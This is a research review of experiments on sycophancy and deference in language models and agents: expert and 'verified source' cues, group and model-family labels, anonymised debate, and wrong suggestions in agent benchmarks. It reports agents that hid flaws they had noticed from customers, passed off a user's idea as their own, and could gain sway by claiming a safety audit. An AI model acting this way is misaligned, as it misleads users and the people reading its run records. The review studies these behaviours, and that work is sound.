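| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 34.7% | 20.4% | 37.0% |

The expert misled all four models most often, even more often than a source that the prompt described as correct 90% of the time, though for Gemma that difference could be due to chance. Nothing in the prompt suggested that the expert was right more than 90% of the time. The order of the other sources varies by model. The student's rates are hard to compare with the others because the student "guessed" the option while everyone else "chose" it. Ravikiran and Vohra don't report how often the neutral sentence led to the same wrong option, so the smallest rates may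 be ordinary variation.

### A verified source or the user

The models in Kumar and Chopra's study differed even more. Their "verified source" note changed 87.5% of Grok-4.20's (xAI) right answers but almost none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The researchers could extract a usable answer from only 77% of Gemini's replies, but that share was the same with and without the note, so the unusable replies probably don't hide a large effect.

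Kumar and Chopra also varied the wording of the note and found that a claim of verification affected Gemma-4-26B far more than a confident tone. The model gave the wrong answer about 10% of the time with no note, 13% after a hedged suggestion and 21% after an assertive one. When the note mentioned a verified source, the rate rose to 66%, and a more authoritative version raised it only to 67%.

Like GPT-5.4, several other models followed the source far more readily than they followed a user who claimed expertise. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of advice added to the rate of wrong answers.

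| Model | Verified source | User who claims to be an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the source states the answer flatly while the user is only "pretty sure". In a stricter version, the prompt named the speaker as either "a verified expert source" or "the user" and then quoted the same claim. The source was still more persuasive, by 20 points in Qwen3.5, 50 in GPT-OSS and 34 in OLMo-3.1, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Moving the claim from below the options to above the question changed these gaps by about two points at most. Phrasing clearly matters, since the gaps were 35, 87 and 59 points when the speaker and the claim shared one sentence. The stricter version reduced the gaps by almost exactly the same proportion in all three models, which is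 surprising given how much they otherwise differ.

Kumar and Chopra then looked for the difference inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity over many prompts with a wrong source, subtracted the average for prompts without one, and treated the result as a "source direction". They found a "user direction" the same way. Removing a direction from the model's activity shows whether the model's deference depends on it.

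| Model | Direction removed | Change in agreement with the source | Change in agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction left most deference to sources intact in all three models. This is good evidence that a method for reducing agreement with users may not protect a model from a false source. It is less clear whether removing the source direction leaves agreement with users intact, since in OLMo-3.1 it reduced that agreement at least as much as removing the user direction did. The two directions are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.995, where 1 means identical. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both mainly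 represent that somebody has endorsed an answer, and that a small remaining part represents who it was.

### When claimed expertise makes little difference

Two studies found that claims of expertise hardly matter. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models of about seven billion parameters a multiple-choice question together with a user's wrong opinion. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, including on questions they would have got wrong anyway. In other versions, the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced practitioner, such as "a professor in computer science". Each model's rate of agreement differed by no more than 4.4 percentage points between these levels.

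In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) report a similar result for 14 newer open models tested on 42,608 factual questions. Accuracy varied by at most two percentage points depending on whether users called themselves experts in the area, experts in another area or non-experts. Telling the model that the user would evaluate its response had a similarly small effect.

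The same study, however, found that expertise had a large effect when the expert was someone other than the user. The models answered about 57% of the questions correctly on their own. Accuracy fell by 16 points when the user wrote that "an expert in this area" had given a wrong answer, the second-largest drop among the 21 wordings. Attributing the answer to ChatGPT had a smaller effect. The largest drop, 29 points, came from "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" This drop may not reflect deference, because the prompt already contains the answer to its own question. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task.

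### Explaining the disagreement

Most of the conflict disappears once the studies are sorted by who claims the expertise. Effects are small when users vouch for themselves and large when the expertise is attributed to a third party. Ni's result also fits, since a note from a professor or quiz organiser misled Qwen3.5 more often than one from another participant. The strongest support comes from Seo and colleagues, who found both effects with the same models and questions, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation.

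Seo and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found more deference to authority because they asked questions open to dispute, such as who was "the father of physics". That may be true of some studies, but it doesn't explain Kumar and Chopra's results, which came from trivia questions with definite answers.

It is less clear why a third party should sway models more than the user does, since both claims are equally easy to fake. Developers may have trained models to resist users' opinions but not those of other sources, as Kumar and Chopra suspect. This would explain why Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 were barely swayed by the user but often followed the source. Models may also treat a "verified source" as an answer key, which they would be right to follow.

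In a contrary result, agreement fell by an average of 13.6% when Wang and colleagues changed "I believe" to "they believe" and described the expert in the third person. The choice of models may explain this. The seven tested included OPT, Pythia and Falcon, which date from 2022 and 2023, before the recent effort to make models less sycophantic. Weak models may also follow any option that a prompt mentions. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave the small model Gemma-2-2b a suggestion from a user who claimed to know nothing about the topic and to be "almost certainly wrong". The model still chose the suggested option 71% of the time, compared with 14% when there was no suggestion. If a model follows an advisor even after such a warning, credentials can't add much to the advisor's influence.

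Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that models don't represent a user's expertise internally. They found that the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B was much the same for beginner, intermediate and advanced users, with similarities of 0.90 to 0.997. But Kumar and Chopra's source and user directions were just as similar, and removing one had a very different effect from removing the other. A small internal difference can therefore change an answer, so the high similarities don't prove that the model didn't represent the user's claimed expertise.

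### Rank among model agents

Rank differs from expertise, because a manager can give orders without knowing more than an employee. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had copies of a model play 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or bishop and priest. In one set of conversations, one agent tried to change the other's mind. In another, one agent asked for something the other should have refused, such as a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged whether each attempt succeeded.

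| Model | Persuasion by junior | Persuasion by senior | Unsafe request by junior | Unsafe request by senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

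Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* overstates the effect of rank when it reports that AI agents "seem to obey authority". The senior agent did better in every comparison, but the junior agents resisted most of their superiors' attempts at persuasion and refused at least 88% of their unsafe requests. The article also reports that junior agents matched their superiors' language more than their superiors matched theirs, but that difference was not statistically significant.

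The gaps of two to six points are also hard to attribute to rank alone. The persuasion dialogues began with the same two borrowed turns, but the agents wrote the rest. A model playing a principal may argue better than one playing a teacher, and a model playing a teacher may be more agreeable with anyone. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by giving a model playing a teacher identical arguments from a principal and from another teacher. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's verdicts in only 80% to 83% of cases, although such errors would more probably shrink a difference between the ranks than create one.

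Vijjini told Science News that the models are copying the dynamics of real conversations. If so, agents may defer more when the roles resemble a familiar human hierarchy. Senior agents could also adopt errors from their subordinates. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) points out that a senior agent's output replaces the work of all the agents below it, so a senior agent that trusts a subordinate's bad report can spoil the whole system's result.

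### Named outlets and journals

A source label can also be a name that the model knows from training. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked them to choose the one with higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets, and the larger models tended to rank the outlets similarly. The researchers repeated the experiment with research papers and online shops.

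Some of these preferences make sense. The models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) found a similar fit between source and topic when it asked models how credible they found vague, profound-sounding statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual leader. The spiritual leader usually scored higher. When the statements used the vocabulary of physics, the scientist scored higher, mainly because the spiritual leader's score fell.

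Other preferences are harder to justify. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave its name, but in only 53% when the prompt gave its X handle. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age and its founding year, even though both give the same information. GPT-4.1 Mini preferred outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but favoured stories from outlets with more followers when choosing between stories. When told to ignore the source, the models mostly failed to do so.

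A forced choice between identical stories shows which outlet a model prefers, but not how strongly, because even a slight preference can settle every choice when nothing else differs. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) measured the strength by making one item worse. They tested 12 models as agents that search for items such as products, hotels or papers on a user's behalf. When an item from a preferred source met one fewer of the user's requirements than an item from a disliked source, the models still chose it about two-thirds of the time. The agents almost never chose the worse item when the sources were swapped.

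### What post-training adds

A common explanation for deference is that people reward models for agreeing with them during post-training. Gupta and colleagues tested this by tracing deference through the stages of training. They used four kinds of misleading cue: a user's suggestion, a false record of the model's own earlier answer, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example that gave a wrong answer to the same question.

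The researchers first looked for the attention heads responsible for the changed answers. When a cue had changed a right answer to a wrong one, they replaced the output of selected heads with their output without the cue, and checked whether the right answer returned. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, replacing eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of these harmful changes across the four kinds of cue, while replacing eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The four biases therefore seem to depend largely on shared components, although the effect was spread over more heads in a larger Qwen model.

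The mechanism behind this deference existed before post-training. Most of the base models, which had learned only to predict text, followed the cues when the questions were in plain text. Copying a base model's weights for the important attention heads into the post-trained model hardly changed how often it deferred. When both versions received plain text, post-training reduced harmful revision in four of six models. Earlier comparisons could easily miss this reduction because most base models can barely answer questions in chat format, so they have few right answers to abandon.

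Post-training makes models follow cues in chat format, even without examples of agreement. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant replies that contained no cues. The model then followed cues at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Training on 200 examples of computer code had nearly the same effect.

The last stage of training, reinforcement learning, increased the cues' influence in 12 of 13 comparisons across two families of open models, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. This stage rewards answers that a program can check, so a reward for pleasing people doesn't easily explain the increase. To find where in the models the change occurred, the researchers ran the models from before and after this stage with each other's attention patterns in six middle layers. When the cue was a user's suggestion, the swap moved each model 61% to 73%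 of the way towards the other's behaviour.

Models therefore seem to learn a mechanism for deferring from ordinary text, and post-training seems to control when and how strongly they use it. This fits Kumar and Chopra's suggestion that models respond to any endorsement in much the same way and make a smaller adjustment for who gave it. The link is tentative because Kumar and Chopra had models write free-form answers, and the shared heads had only a modest role when models answered that way. Also, none of the four cues included a label of expertise. Models could have learned to favour experts from text in which experts are usually right, or from later training. Testing a model on Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts at each stage of its training would help to show which.

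## Group labels, model names and anonymous peers in language models

A model has some reason to follow a peer labelled as an expert, because experts are right more often than other people. A label such as "Group Blue" gives no information about how often a peer is right, so a model that accepts different answers because of it is responding to something other than evidence.

### Peers from the same group or another one

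Soffer and colleagues repeated their experiment on allies, which had used unlabelled peers, with three pairs of group labels. They told the model which group it belonged to in a sentence of the system message, and labelled each of the seven peers' answers with a group. The first version used Blue and Green, with no explanation. The second labelled peers as AI assistants or human participants, and the third as members of the model's own family (Llama, Gemma or Qwen) or GPT models. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's line-comparison task, science exam questions and logic puzzles.

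All seven peers gave the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the 12 models adopted that answer on questions they had answered correctly on their own.

| Groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Without labels the rate was 13.3%. A shared group label raised it by about 3 points, and a different group label lowered it by about 6. The gap was widest with the meaningless colours. Swapping the colours changed almost nothing, so the models weren't simply reacting to the word "Blue".

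Every majority in the experiment was wrong, so ignoring one for any reason improved a model's score. The models were not being more careful when they resisted outsiders, and they would presumably reject right answers from outsiders too. Soffer and colleagues did not test this.

Human peers seem to be an exception, because they misled the models about as often as unlabelled peers did. Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations. Developers train models to take human input seriously, which may cancel the models' usual tendency to give outsiders less weight. Or models may treat unlabelled "participants" in a study as human, in which case the 13.3% already describes human peers and there is no exception. Comparing the two labelled groups directly avoids this problem. The models followed AI peers 5.6 points more often than human peers, and the difference was consistent enough across models that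 it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Soffer and colleagues describe these effects as much smaller than those in the human experiment by Abrams and colleagues. That is true of students who answered aloud, for whom the gap between the two groups was 50 points, compared with 9 for the models. But when students wrote their answers privately, the gap was only 7 points. The private condition may be the fairer comparison, because nothing in the prompts indicated that the peers would see the model's answer. Even so, the tasks differ too much to draw strong conclusions from the similar gaps.

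### A right answer from an outsider

Soffer and colleagues then replaced one of the seven wrong peers with an ally. An ally had made little difference on average without labels, but with labels, its effect depended on which group it came from.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

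When an outsider gave the right answer, the models became more likely to accept their own group's wrong one, even though one vote had moved from the wrong answer to the right one. A single Green label in a list of Blue ones may draw attention to the boundary between the groups in a way that seven identical labels do not. That would also explain why an ally from the model's own group helped only against a majority of outsiders.

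Soffer and colleagues are most concerned about cases where a lone human corrects a group of AI agents, and warn that the human may no longer have the final word. The evidence for this is weak. A human ally raised conformity to an AI majority from 17.4% to 20.0%, but the difference is barely statistically significant, and the paper makes many such comparisons without correcting for their number. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, a human ally lowered conformity from 8.1% to 6.9%.

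Reasoning also halved conformity to unlabelled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%. According to Soffer and colleagues, it neutralised most group effects, because the rates for the model's own group (8.1%) and the other group (5.6%) no longer differed reliably from the rate for unlabelled peers. But the two group rates still differed reliably from each other, although reasoning reduced the gap between them by about three-quarters, from 9.1 points to 2.4.

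Labels such as "safety-audited agent" had larger effects than colours. An audit may be evidence of how an agent behaves, but not of whether it can answer exam questions. When the prompt didn't mention the model's own status, the model adopted the wrong answer in 19.6% of cases if its peers had a safety credential and 6.2% if they lacked one. The highest rate in the study, 35.8%, came when the model and the wrong majority both had the credential and the one peer with the right answer did not, compared with 23.5% when nobody dissented. An agent that writes its own label could therefore gain this influence just by claiming to have passed an audit.

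### Named and secret ballots

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to being observed. In their scenario, 20 participants vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gives the model a private preference for one fruit and reports that other people (four in the main results) prefer the other fruit. It also describes the ballot as either secret or named, with named votes visible to the whole group.

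Four of the six models switched to the other fruit more often when the ballot was named: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 70B switched every time. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot, but switched much more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not react to either change.

Neither fruit is the right answer, so the experiment shows conformity and not error, and agreeing with colleagues on such a question may even be polite. The prompt also assigned the models their initial view, so they had no view of their own to abandon. The 120 runs per condition provide less evidence than they seem to, because most of the models ran at settings that make them give nearly the same reply to the same prompt each time.

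Bito and colleagues interpret the difference between the two ballots as a sign of normative influence, but the models may just be continuing a familiar story about office votes. Either way, agents in a group may agree too readily if they can see one another's votes. It is less clear whether a named ballot would make a model give up a right answer, since Shapira and colleagues found that being seen by the user made little difference. Adding the two ballot sentences to the questions used by Soffer and colleagues would be a good test.

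A second experiment by Bito and colleagues suggests how an uninformative label might gain influence. The prompt included a record of earlier meetings in which the group had repeatedly backed a speaker in a green shirt. A different speaker, wearing green or yellow, then recommended a fruit. Three of the six models followed the recommendation more often when the shirt was green, one followed it less often, and two never followed it. This evidence is weak, but it fits a theory about people in which an irrelevant attribute becomes a sign of status once they have seen influential group members with it.

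### Family names in groups that interact

In these experiments, only one model responded, and the researchers wrote what the other participants said. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9, 12 or 25 live agents in a group, drawn from up to five families of open models, including Gemma 4, GPT-OSS and Qwen3.6. In one game the agents had to elect a leader by a three-quarters majority, and in the other they had to agree, round after round, on which agent to remove. Each agent voted and messaged two others in every round.

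The researchers showed the agents no family names, everyone's true family name, or names shuffled so that every agent's label was false. They recorded how often each agent's contacts later voted the same way it had, used an algorithm to sort the agents into clusters, and scored how well the clusters matched the groups. A score of 0 is expected by chance, and 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the range of scores across group sizes. For groups without labels, the scores measure how well the clusters matched the agents' true families.

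| What the agents saw | Electing a leader | Removing agents |
|---|---|---|
| No family names | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| False family names | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

Groups split into factions in all 24 experiments with family names and in none of the 12 without them. When the names were false, the factions mostly followed the names rather than the true families. Colour labels had the same effect as family names, so the models' opinions of Gemma or Qwen can't be the main cause. Few agents could have noticed that their label was wrong. When asked which family they belonged to, the models repeated a false label in 78% of answers, and without a label they named their own family in only 35%.

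The factions made it harder to reach a decision. When true family names were shown, the groups' success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and they used about 30% more rounds and 55% more text. These success rates exclude the removal game with 25 agents, which was too hard to be informative because 8 of 100 groups succeeded without labels and none succeeded with them.

Success in both games means only that the agents agreed. Del Giudice and colleagues also tested groups on difficult science questions, where each group elected a leader whose answer became the group's answer. A group failed if it elected an agent with a wrong answer or elected nobody within 20 rounds. With nine agents, the success rate was 81.8% without labels, 75.0% with true model family names and 72.0% with false ones. With twelve, it was 72.2%, 64.1% and 61.9%. Labelled groups took longer to elect a leader, so missed deadlines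 may account for much of the drop in success. The study is good evidence that family names make agreement harder, but it doesn't show that they help wrong answers to spread.

### Hiding which answer is the model's own

Even without names, a typical debate prompt labels the answers by telling each model which one is its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied the effect of removing this label. Five copies of a model answered a question with reasons. Each then read its own answer and that of one other copy, and answered again. The standard prompt introduced the two as "your most recent opinion" and the opinions of "other agents". The anonymised prompt listed both as agents' opinions, in random order.

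Choi and colleagues looked only at cases in which the two answers differed, and defined

conformity = P(new answer = the peer's earlier answer)

obstinacy = P(new answer = the model's own earlier answer)

The two can add up to less than 1 because the model may pick a third option. Conformity here includes changes for the better, unlike the conformity rates given above.

To separate the effect of the label from that of the model's beliefs, Choi and colleagues represent a belief as a number of points on each option. The model chooses an option with a probability equal to its share of the points. After reading the two answers, it adds *w*self points to its own answer and *w*peer points to the peer's. If *b*self and *b*peer are the points on the two answers beforehand, and *B* is the total afterwards, then

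conformity − obstinacy = (*b*peer − *b*self) ÷ *B* + (*w*peer − *w*self) ÷ *B*

The first term, the belief difference, is how much more plausible the model already rated the peer's answer than its own. The second, the identity bias, is the extra weight the model gives an answer because it came from a peer.

Suppose a model has 5 points on its own answer, 3 on the peer's and 2 on the remaining options. It then adds 1 point to its own answer and 4 to the peer's, for a total of 15. Conformity is 7/15, or 0.47, and obstinacy is 6/15, or 0.40. The model now favours the peer's answer, although it initially gave its own more points. The gap of 0.07 is the sum of a belief difference of −0.13 and an identity bias of +0.20. If the prompt is anonymised and the model adds 2.5 points to each answer instead, conformity falls to 0.37 and obstinacy rises to 0.50. The gap is then just the belief difference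 of −0.13.

Nobody can observe the points, so Choi and colleagues estimate the identity bias by subtracting the gap under the anonymised prompt from the gap under the standard one. With copies of a single model, the anonymised gap should be zero on average, because the prompt does not show which of the two answers each copy wrote. The table shows the gaps on professional medicine questions from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark.

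| Model | Standard prompt | Anonymised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.608 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.435 | 0.027 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.151 | −0.157 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.082 | −0.067 |

When answers were anonymised, Qwen2.5-32B's conformity fell from 0.800 to 0.512 and its obstinacy rose from 0.192 to 0.488, so it went from usually adopting the peer's answer to choosing almost evenly between that answer and its own. Across four benchmarks, 18 of the 20 estimates of identity bias favoured the peer, and the other two, both for Mistral, favoured the model's own answer. The small estimates are not very reliable, because Llama's gap between conformity and obstinacy was −0.157 with anonymised answers, when it should have been zero.

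Choi and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Kumaran and colleagues, whose Gemma model favoured an answer labelled as its own, and with Ni's finding that the label on a worked solution made little difference. The design of the prompts may explain the conflict. The standard prompt always puts the peer's answer second and ends with an instruction to "consider these agents' opinions", which in that prompt means the peer's. The anonymised prompt shuffles the answers and applies the instruction to both. Some of the reported identity bias may be an effect of order, like the one Zhang and colleagues found, or of the model following the instruction. Choi and colleagues could check this by keeping the labels and shuffling only the order.

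Whatever the cause, the anonymised prompt reduced changes from right to wrong answers (harmful revision) more than changes from wrong to right (beneficial revision). For Qwen2.5-32B on the medicine questions, the rate of harmful revision was 64.3% lower than under the standard prompt, and the rate of beneficial revision was 14.9% lower. As an invented example, rates of 70% for harmful revision and 90% for beneficial revision under the standard prompt would match the overall conformity of 0.800. At those rates, two copies that disagree, one of them right, would end with an average of 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 right answers between them. The anonymised prompt would lower the rates to about 25% and 77%, raising the average to about 1.5.

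Yet the accuracy of the debates stayed much the same, probably in part because copies of a capable model seldom disagree on these questions, and because the group's answer was a majority vote among five, which already overrules most individual mistakes. Anonymity can also do harm. Choi and colleagues examined five cases in which Llama kept a right answer under the standard prompt but lost it under the anonymised one. In four of them, Llama gave all the answers equal weight and settled on a wrong one.

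### When a label is evidence

Copies of one model are equally accurate, so a copy learns nothing about the right answer from being told which one it wrote. Hiding that label removes a possible bias at no cost in evidence. The calculation changes if the peer is better. Suppose a model is right on 60% of two-option questions and its peer on 85%, with independent errors. They disagree on 43% of questions, and when they do, the chance that the peer is right is

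(0.85 × 0.40) ÷ (0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60) = 79%

With labels, the model can be right 85% of the time by always following the peer. If it sees two unlabeled answers and has no other information, it must guess whenever they differ, and its accuracy falls to 72.5%.

Choi and colleagues tested for this kind of loss by giving copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles, including "Doctor" and "Assistant", for the medicine questions. Anonymising the prompt lowered conformity to the Doctor from 52.2% to 34.8% and to the Assistant from 64.3% to 42.9%. Both rates fell by a third, and the researchers conclude that anonymity did not specifically suppress deference to the expert.

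However, the Doctor was not a real expert, since both roles answered about 80% of the questions correctly. The agents may not have known which peer was the doctor, because the standard prompt distinguishes only between the model's own opinion and those of other agents. The figures for the Doctor may also rest on few cases, as they match counts as small as 12 and 8 out of 23. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that larger and more realistic differences in expertise still need testing, so it is not yet known how much hiding a real expert's label would harm a debate.

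Family names do carry some evidence, because models from one family probably make similar mistakes. A model should therefore give less weight to agreement from its own family than to agreement from other models. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, the models did the reverse and followed their own family more than twice as often as they followed GPT models. An informative label can thus make a decision worse if the model gives more weight to advice it should discount.

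Del Giudice and colleagues suggest hiding model family names from the agents but recording them in the program that coordinates the agents, so that it could count three matching answers from one family as fewer than three independent votes. They would still let agents see descriptions of one another's task-relevant abilities. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), in which eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups shared out points over ten rounds, offers some support for this. It attributes the agents' favouritism mainly to copying behaviour they had observed, which the group label then led them to extend to strangers. An individual's reputation overrode the label when the model could keep track of it.

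A track record might therefore replace a group label, but only for models that use it, unlike the Qwen3-32B that Ravikiran and Vohra tested.

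## Bad advice to agents that act with tools

An agent can often test advice by running the code, opening the file or searching for the fact, while a model that answers an exam question can only weigh advice against what it already knows. This should make wrong suggestions easier for the agent to reject. But an agent builds each step on earlier ones, and it can't always undo its actions. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, points out that a wrong early choice can steer every later tool call and lead to a coherent but incorrect result. Such mistakes can be hard to trace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents, in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

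In an early demonstration, *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation* (Hou, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a model that saw at most an excerpt of a text answered questions about it. The closest thing it had to a tool was the ability to question an assistant, GPT-4, that had far more of the text. When the researchers gave the assistant a wrong answer and told it that the answer was right, the questioner's accuracy was 15 to 23 points lower than with a truthful assistant. When they gave it the right answer and asked it to lie subtly, accuracy was only 4 to 7 points lower, perhaps because safety training had made GPT-4 less likely to deceive. An advisor that has been misinformed can therefore do more harm than one trying to deceive. Even so, the questioners did better with a misleading assistant than with none.

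### How XYEval works

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, tested how agents respond when the person who sets a task also suggests a wrong way to do it. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, named the test after the "XY problem", in which someone asks about an attempted solution X instead of the real problem Y. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take a task from an existing benchmark, along with its correct solution.
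2. A generator, usually a language model, uses these to write a plausible suggestion that should make an agent fail. The suggestion usually starts with "I think" and sounds confident.
3. The researchers append the suggestion to the task's instructions. The right solution and the scoring stay the same.
4. They run the agent with and without the suggestion and compare the scores:

relative drop = (score with the suggestion − original score) ÷ original score

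An agent that normally solves 80 tasks out of 100, but only 60 with wrong suggestions, has a relative drop of −25%.

In SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, agents fix bugs in real software. In Terminal-Bench they complete tasks on a command line, in MCP-Atlas they find information with many different tools, and in τ²-bench they serve a simulated customer. The sixth benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of hard academic questions that the model answers in a single response. The table shows the relative change in score.

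| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | −11.2% | −22.7% | −26.5% | −37.2% | −25.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | −16.1% | −20.5% | −10.5% | −9.2% | −10.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | −16.2% | −16.5% | +2.4% | −20.3% | −30.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | −9.1% | −24.2% | −20.0% | −34.4% | −46.7% |
| MCP-Atlas | −6.0% | −20.6% | −17.8% | −18.0% | −26.2% |
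| Humanity's Last Exam | −8.7% | −15.9% | −6.3% | −11.6% | −11.2% |

The largest drop was on Terminal-Bench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 67.4% of the tasks without suggestions and 36.0% with them. Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest drop on three of the six benchmarks. Its smaller drop on Terminal-Bench may partly reflect the source of the suggestions. Each Gemini model received suggestions it had written itself, while Opus and GPT-5.5 received suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a model may be more likely to accept suggestions it wrote. On SWE-bench Verified, where Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote every suggestion, Opus had a larger drop than any of the Gemini models.

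The only improvement, by Gemini 3.7 Flash on SWE-bench Pro, was three tasks out of 200. Wu and colleagues say the wrong suggestions may have prompted useful exploration, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

Wu and colleagues also report larger drops on the tasks each model had originally solved. An agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time without any advice, so these drops don't isolate the effect of the advice, although the researchers say they do. Judging by the percentages, Opus failed 14 of the 55 Terminal-Bench tasks it had solved before, but solved nine it had failed. The wrong suggestions presumably didn't help with those nine, so many of the 14 failures were probably ordinary variation too. The net loss of five tasks is a better measure of the advice's effect.

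### When agents give in

Wu and colleagues had a language model read the run records and mark where agents agreed or disagreed with the user's suggestion. In failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, agents typically agreed early. In successful runs, they either rejected the suggestion at once or gathered evidence against it as they worked. Agents took nearly the same number of steps per task with and without the suggestion, so the misled agents worked for about as long but took the wrong approach.

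An agent that starts out wrong can sometimes recover if it can see its mistake. When Wu and colleagues ordered two of the models to follow the wrong suggestions exactly, Gemini 3.1 Pro still fixed 50.2% of the bugs, compared with 68.8% without that order, and Gemini 3.5 Flash fixed 60.6%, compared with 70.8%. The researchers attribute this resilience to the agents' ability to run tests and correct themselves.

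When agents agreed, they most often accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it (54% to 89% of cases, depending on the model). They appealed to the user's authority in 2% to 10% of cases. The agents therefore seem to have treated the suggestion mostly as information and only occasionally as an order.

Agents sometimes presented the user's idea as their own. In one run, the user blamed a bug on a function called "stack", and the agent later wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself". An agent might have the same wrong idea unprompted, so Wu and colleagues also counted such first-person claims in runs without the suggestion. The suggestion more than doubled the share of these claims in both models examined. Someone reading the record of a run like this could easily miss that the idea came from the user. Wu and colleagues did not test whether restating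 the idea also makes the agent less likely to drop it, but it might, since Gemma kept a visible answer more often when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own.

### Customers who insist

In τ²-bench, the simulated customer asks for help and suggests a mistaken remedy, such as cancelling an order. The customer normally drops the idea as soon as the agent objects. In a harder variant, tested on the three Gemini models, the customer drops it only after the agent fully explains why it won't help.

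The insistent customer lowered agents' performance only slightly more than the ordinary one. On the airline tasks, where agents did worst, performance dropped by 48% to 53% with the ordinary customer and by 52% to 53% with the insistent one. Insistence added at most five points to the drop in each of the three areas of service, and in one case agents did slightly better with the insistent customer.

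Agents recognised the flaw in their private reasoning in 92% of runs on average, but in 23% to 34% of those runs, depending on the model, they never mentioned it to the customer.

Some of these failures are debatable. In one example, a customer who wanted to change the colour of some T-shirts decided to cancel the order instead, and confirmed this when the agent asked. The benchmark counts the cancellation as a failure, but customers are entitled to change their minds, and many human assistants would also have cancelled the order. τ²-bench scores therefore partly measure obedience to a customer, which is different from believing bad advice.

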